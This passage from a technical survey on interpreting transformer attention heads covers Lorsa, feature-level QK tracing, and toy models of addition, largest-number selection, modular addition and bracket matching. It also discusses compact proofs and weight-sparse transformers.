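3. It writes the result along a single direction. At each position, only the most active units contribute to the layer's output.

Training minimizes the squared difference between this output and that of the original layer.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
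| QK circuits in the replacement | 96 | 256 |
| Units in the replacement | 6,144 | 32,768 |
| Units per original head | 512 | 1,024 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |

In one test, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the original layer's output unexplained. Kissane and colleagues measured how their autoencoders' reconstructions affected GPT-2 small's predictions. With an average of 3 to 21 active features per token, depending on the layer, the reconstructions kept 76% to 99% of the improvement in predictions that the layer's original output gives over an output of zero. The two measures are not comparable, and Lorsa has the harder task because it must predict a layer's output from the layer's input, whereas the autoencoders reconstruct the output from itself.

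The units are often very specific. When Llama-3.1-8B processes "36 + 62 =", three of them respond to the first number. One detects numbers from 27 to 43, another those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more units identify 62 in a similar way.

He and colleagues also traced the units in Pythia-160M back to the original heads, counting how many heads accounted for 90% of each unit's output. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more. In the paper's main text, however, the share spread over several heads is only 25%. One unit that performs induction for the word "you" drew almost equally on two induction heads.

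These numbers do not mean that a head has 500 or 1,000 functions. He and colleagues report that most of the units are inactive. The design also splits some functions artificially, because each unit can write in only one direction. Luger and colleagues note that copying by induction, which may be a single function, becomes many units, such as one for "you" and another for last names. When Jermyn and colleagues clustered features with similar mixtures of heads, they found no natural cluster size, and the sizes followed a smooth power law.

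Researchers have started to use Lorsa units to trace computations. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that show these units together with features from the feed-forward networks.

### Tracing attention through features

Kamath and colleagues keep the original heads but explain them in terms of features. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of feature directions $u_f$ with activities $a_f$. Because a score is linear in both the query position's vector and the key position's vector, it splits into one term for each pair of features:

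$$x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} \approx \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; u_f W_Q W_K^{\top} u_g^{\top}$$

The largest terms show why the head attended from position i to position j. The researchers then calculate how much of feature g's effect on a feature t in the next layer passes through each head. This amount is proportional to the head's attention weight times $u_g W_V W_O u_t^{\top}$. If two heads contribute 0.6 and 0.2, the first accounts for 75% of the connection.

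Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". One set of heads records at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is an aunt's name. Suppressing the features for an aunt's or uncle's name in the keys of 3% to 10% of the model's heads stopped the copying, and Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead. When the researchers prevented the remaining heads from changing their attention in response, suppressing the features in fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

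With this method, Kamath and colleagues also found an unexpected division of labor between heads. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, "concordance heads" attend from the color to "banana" if the two fit together, and "discordance heads" do so if they do not, so Haiku does not seem to recall the banana's color first and then compare it with the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, so their function is not limited to colors.

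This method explains individual scores but not the competition between positions in the softmax. A head might attend to a token mainly because every alternative scored even lower, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

Other methods look for structure within a head's QK circuit. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space of queries and keys into low-rank parts with recognizable meanings. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) uses a standard matrix decomposition for a similar purpose. As training progressed, fewer of the resulting parts accounted for most of the attention in the Pythia heads that solve the name task.

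*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses rank-1 components that are not confined to single heads. Training favors components that can be removed on inputs where they aren't needed, even when an adversary chooses which of the unneeded ones to remove. One query component that responds to verbs like "is" and one key component together detect "it" followed by such a verb. This function is spread across several heads, so describing it head by head would split it into incomplete parts.

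### Whether the head is the right unit

The architecture gives heads some independence because each has its own softmax, so scores compete only within a head. Lorsa provides evidence that this matters. Its fit became much worse when its QK circuits were narrower or fewer than the original heads, but freezing them at the original heads' values raised the unexplained variance only from about 11.3% to 12.4%. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to rebuild attention patterns from rank-1 QK features, and could not get the error below about 25% with a reasonable number of active features.

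Some functions also correspond closely to particular heads. The induction features in Jermyn and colleagues' transcoder relied mainly on known induction heads. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes specialized heads in Mistral-7B using short lists of tokens that approximate their outputs.

A head's output is easier to divide into parts than its attention pattern, and those parts often span several heads. Different heads can also have similar attention patterns. *ProxyAttn* (2025) reports that on texts of 8,000 tokens, most heads of a Llama model focused on largely the same tokens and differed mainly in how widely they spread their attention. The evidence suggests that heads are reasonable units for explaining where a model attends, but poor ones for explaining what it does with the information.

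Each layer of a single-head model has only one head that could have moved a piece of information, but that head can still mix several functions. Haiku's line-width head combines three functions that start from different tokens: the end of a year, the end of a word and a line break. One head can perform all three because they are rarely active in the same softmax. In a model the size of the original transformer, a full-width head has 512 dimensions instead of 64, which gives it even more room to keep their outputs separate.

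Functions that start from the same token are harder to combine, because one head has only one set of attention weights for each query. A single-head model would have to blend them or move some to other layers. Superposition between heads in the same layer would be impossible, but a function could still be spread over several layers, so researchers would still need sparse autoencoders or similar methods to separate the functions of a single head.

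## Reverse-engineering small models with one or few heads

One way to test whether fewer heads make a model easier to understand is to train the same small model with different numbers of heads and compare what the heads do. Quirke and Barez (2023) did this for addition in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. Their one-layer transformers take a question such as "54321+77779=" and output the answer, 132100, one digit at a time from left to right. Models with two, three and four heads all learned the task, but they split the calculation differently among their heads.

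| Heads | Attention patterns | Likely division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One head attends to several pairs of digits at once | Several tasks share a head |
| 3 | The patterns are distinct and do not overlap | Each head has its own task |
| 4 | Two heads have the same pattern | Two heads split one task |

In the four-head model, removing one of the two matching heads raised the loss, so the duplicate was not just a spare.

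Three heads probably fit this task because each answer digit depends mainly on three pairs of digits. The model writes the thousands digit before the hundreds digit, so it must first work out whether there will be a carry. One head attends to the two thousands digits and adds them without any carry, which gives ten possible results. Another checks whether the hundreds digits add up to less than 9, exactly 9, or more. The third checks whether the tens digits produce a carry. Together, these give 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez suggest that the feed-forward network has memorized the right digit for each, although they did not test this. Attending to two digits at once is not a problem here, because their order does not affect the sum.

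They tested the heads' roles by replacing each head's output with its average. On questions without carries, this raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7 for the summing head, but only to 0.08 for either of the other heads.

The explanation also predicts errors on sums like 445 + 555, where a carry from the units passes through the tens and hundreds into the thousands. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do, but no head attends to the units when the model computes the thousands digit. The algorithm therefore gives 0 there instead of 1. Quirke and Barez confirmed that the model does badly on such questions.

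In this task, the clearest model had an intermediate number of heads. The evidence is limited because the researchers judged clarity by looking at attention patterns, explained only the three-head model in detail, and did not report a one-head model. A one-head model would have to fit all three lookups into a single attention pattern or use another algorithm.

### A single head that finds the largest number

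One head works best when there is only one thing to find. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 attention-only models to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer and one head, and the model width and head size were both 32. The models differed only in their random starting weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

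All of them learned the same method, which is to attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that receives the most attention. The score of a number rises by about 1.236 for each step up, whatever the last number in the input is. A number therefore gets $e^{1.236} \approx 3.44$ times the weight of the number just below it. The OV circuit then raises the output score of an attended number by about 21.7 more than it raises the average score of the others. With these averages, the arithmetic for two inputs looks like this:

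| Input | Weight on 41 | Total weight on 40 | Lead of 41 over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 12, 40, 41 | 0.775 | 0.225 | 11.9 |
| 40, 40, 40, 41 | 0.534 | 0.466 | 1.5 |

The second input is much closer because the weights on the three copies of 40 add up. With a fifth number, four copies of 40 would outweigh a single 41.

The explanation leaves out some small effects. The last number also affects the output directly through the residual stream, by 2.54 on average, which could decide a case as close as the second one. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing its effect on attention left accuracy almost unchanged.

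The table of attention scores is almost exactly rank 1, since its largest singular value is about 620 times the second largest. The head therefore selects almost entirely along one direction. Amsel and colleagues' full-width head learned a similarly simple scoring matrix for the farthest-point task.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues used their explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Each proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights and a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the amount of computation it takes.

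The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. It gives the model's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that a softmax average has a simple numerator and denominator. Take the input 3, 17, 50, 20, and compare the score of some wrong answer with that of 50. Multiplying the difference by the positive softmax denominator leaves a sum with one term per number, as in the earlier proofs about XOR:

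$$f(3) + f(17) + f(50) + f(20)$$

The terms depend on the last number, 20, because it supplies the query, but not on each other. Now consider two simpler inputs, 3, 3, 50, 20 and 17, 17, 50, 20. Their sums are

$$2f(3) + f(50) + f(20) \quad \text{and} \quad 2f(17) + f(50) + f(20)$$

and the average of the two is the original sum. If the wrong answer loses to 50 on both of the simpler inputs, it must also lose on the original one. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other. It allows for the small effects of position by assuming the worst possible order.

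This shortcut depends on having a single head. Two heads have different softmax denominators, so the total no longer splits into one term per number. For example, the two-head XOR model gives the same answer on 00 and 11 but a different one on 01, so the answers on the two simple inputs don't determine the answer on the mixed one. Models with several heads may have other short proofs, but those need a different argument.

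Gross and colleagues shortened the proof further by grouping all numbers well below the maximum and assuming the worst case for the group. In some versions, they also replaced the matrix of attention scores with a low-rank approximation and bounded the error. The last column of the table shows roughly how many values a proof must still take from the model because the explanation does not supply them.

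| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Group them and approximate the scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The models are equally accurate in every row, but the bounds fall, and some of the cruder proofs guarantee almost nothing. Each proof has to use the worst case for whatever its approximations leave out, and it adds these worst cases together even when they cannot occur at the same time. Suppose one part of the model contributes 0 or 10 to the correct answer's lead, and another contributes 10 whenever the first contributes 0, and 0 otherwise. The total is always 10, but adding the separate minimums gives 0. Correcting for this kind of dependence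 raised the bound in the third row from 34.9% to 70.2%.

For proofs of the same length, better explanations gave better bounds. In proofs that treated the score table as rank 1, the guarantee tended to be higher for models whose table was closer to rank 1. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and simple any explanation of a model's mechanism is. This is a stricter test than inspecting attention patterns, and the explanations of the single-head models pass it only in part. Gross and colleagues could not find a short way to prove that the OV circuit copies correctly, even though multiplying out the whole table clearly shows that it does.

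### Modular addition with four heads

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer model that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. The model has four heads of size 32 and a feed-forward network with 512 hidden units. The input has the form "a b =", and the model computes its answer at the equals sign.

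The model treats addition as rotation around a circle:

1. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, for five values of k.
2. It combines the two numbers into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. It gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five values of k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

A single value of k would not separate the answers well. An answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998 for k = 14, but it gets −0.990 for k = 35, so summing over k rules it out.

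The second step requires products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and attention can produce them because it multiplies weights by values. In two of the heads, the weights on a and b are roughly ½ + u and ½ − u, where u is proportional to the difference between two cosines. In simplified form, with u = γ(cos wa − cos wb) and the cosines themselves as values, the output is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + u\right)\cos wa + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - u\right)\cos wb = \tfrac{1}{2}(\cos wa + \cos wb) + \gamma(\cos wa - \cos wb)^2$$

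Expanding the square gives the product cos(wa)cos(wb). Each of these heads forms this product for one value of k. The feed-forward network presumably forms the products for the other three values, so the model does not strictly need heads for this step.

The remaining two heads would be easy to misread. Each has a regular attention pattern that follows k = 42, so each seems to be part of the calculation for that value. But their patterns are opposites. If one head gives a weight of 0.7 to a and 0.3 to b, the other gives about 0.3 to a and 0.7 to b. They also write nearly the same output for any number they attend to, so their sum is

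$$0.7\,v(a) + 0.3\,v(b) + 0.3\,v(a) + 0.7\,v(b) = v(a) + v(b)$$

The pattern cancels out, and together the heads strengthen the representation of both numbers. One head with equal weights and an output twice as large could have the same effect. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the model uses two heads because training penalized large weights, which kept the original token vectors small.

The one-head theorem of Viswanathan and colleagues covers the parity of a + b in a model of this kind. If each number can take only one even and one odd value, the parity of the sum is the XOR of two bits, and the query is always the equals sign, so the theorem applies. Viswanathan and colleagues point out that such theorems help distinguish computations that the architecture forces a model to spread over several heads from those that training merely happened to spread. The pair of opposite heads seems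 to be an example of the second kind.

The number of heads does not explain why researchers could understand this model so well. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies the same representation in a fully connected network, which has no attention heads. The task has a compact mathematical solution that researchers can recognize, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led models to learn a different mechanism for it.

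### One head with a misleading pattern

One head per layer does not guarantee a readable attention pattern. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of two types of brackets, nested up to four deep. The models had to predict the type of a closing bracket. After "([]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")".

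An obvious method is to attend to the last bracket that is still open. Earlier work had reported such attention patterns. Most of these models did not learn them, though all reached at least 97% accuracy. The researchers trained 40 models from different random weights and compared their attention patterns on the same string. The average squared difference was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 for completely random patterns.

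The models have so much freedom because they can solve the task without selecting any particular bracket. If the first layer computes the type and depth of each bracket, the second layer can give each opening bracket a value vector for its type and depth, and give the matching closing bracket the negative of that vector. When the head attends equally to every bracket in "([][]", each "[" cancels the "]" that follows it. Only the vector for "(" is left, and the feed-forward network can use it to predict ")". Models that Wen and colleagues restricted to uniform attention exceeded 99% accuracy.

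Such a solution relies on matching brackets cancelling, which depends on the values as well as the attention weights. Wen and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the first layer and normalization, a model needs this cancellation to be optimal on strings of any length. A matched pair should not affect the next prediction, but if each pair left even a small remainder, many pairs would eventually outweigh the bracket that is still open. Among models trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, those with better cancellation tended to be more accurate on strings of 400 to 500.

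A clear attention pattern can be just as misleading. In another test, a one-layer model learned to copy its input with more than 90% accuracy while its attention seemed to go only to closing brackets. Copying does not require attention, since the residual stream already carries each token to the output, yet the pattern suggests that closing brackets play a role.

By contrast, all 151 largest-number models learned the same method, although they also had one head. This is probably partly because they had no feed-forward network to decode other arrangements, which left attention with fewer ways to solve the task. The bracket models also became more alike when Wen and colleagues gave them a fixed first layer that supplied only the type and depth of each bracket. The average difference between patterns fell from 2.20 to 0.24. Readability seems to depend more on how much freedom the rest of the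 model has than on the number of heads.

### Models trained to be readable

Researchers can restrict a model's connections instead of its heads. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

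The researchers worked out three circuits by hand:

| Task | Heads | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with a single or double quote | 1 | Attends to the opening quote and copies its type |
| Close a list with one bracket or two | 2 | The first measures how deeply the list is nested, and the second turns this into a yes-or-no signal |
| Choose the right operation for a variable | 2 | The first copies the variable's name to the place that shows its type, and the second finds that place and copies the type |

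In the first circuit, one neuron detects both kinds of opening quote and supplies the key. A second neuron, which is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, supplies the value. The head uses only one dimension of its keys and one of its values. Together, the components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them.

The circuit for lists again includes a head whose attention pattern reveals very little, because it attends about equally to all earlier tokens. The head averages a signal that marks opening brackets. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, while two among 40 give 0.05, the same as one among 20. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so explaining a sparse model can reveal a weakness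 in models that are harder to interpret.

Sparse weights make it easier to see which parts of a head a task uses and what those parts connect to, which helps separate the functions of a polysemantic head. These models' readability does not come from having few heads. The heads in the first two circuits are numbered 82 and 125, which indicates that each layer has many.

Sparsity makes a model only partly understandable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters. A language model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers checked them on new text by removing the weight everywhere except where the description applied, then only where it applied. To pass, a description had to preserve at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and no more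 than 25% in the second. By the strictest measure, 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. The sample included only feed-forward weights, so the result does not show whether weights inside attention heads are equally interpretable.

### Extending the methods to larger models

The methods in this section become harder to use as models grow, even when each layer has only one head. Gross and colleagues chose inputs of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could check every case. Their shorter proofs don't require checking every case, but worst-case errors multiply from one component to the next. When they approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the guaranteed limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made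 the proof useless. This happened within a single head, and a deep single-head model has many more matrices in sequence, as well as feed-forward networks and normalization, which these proofs do not cover.

The manual work is also hard to scale. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of effort for a model with one task and one circuit, while larger models have more and bigger circuits. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits in the sparse models, and they had picked those tasks because the circuits looked simple.

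Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep sparsely trained models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, although making a model larger while fixing its number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its readability. Sparse training is also so inefficient that they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

They therefore propose training a sparse model as a readable substitute for an existing ordinary model. Small networks called bridges translate between the two models' residual streams before every attention layer and every feed-forward network, and training pushes the sparse model to reproduce the original's computations. The results are promising but preliminary. Because the bridges connect residual streams rather than individual heads, a head in the sparse model need not correspond to any head in the original.
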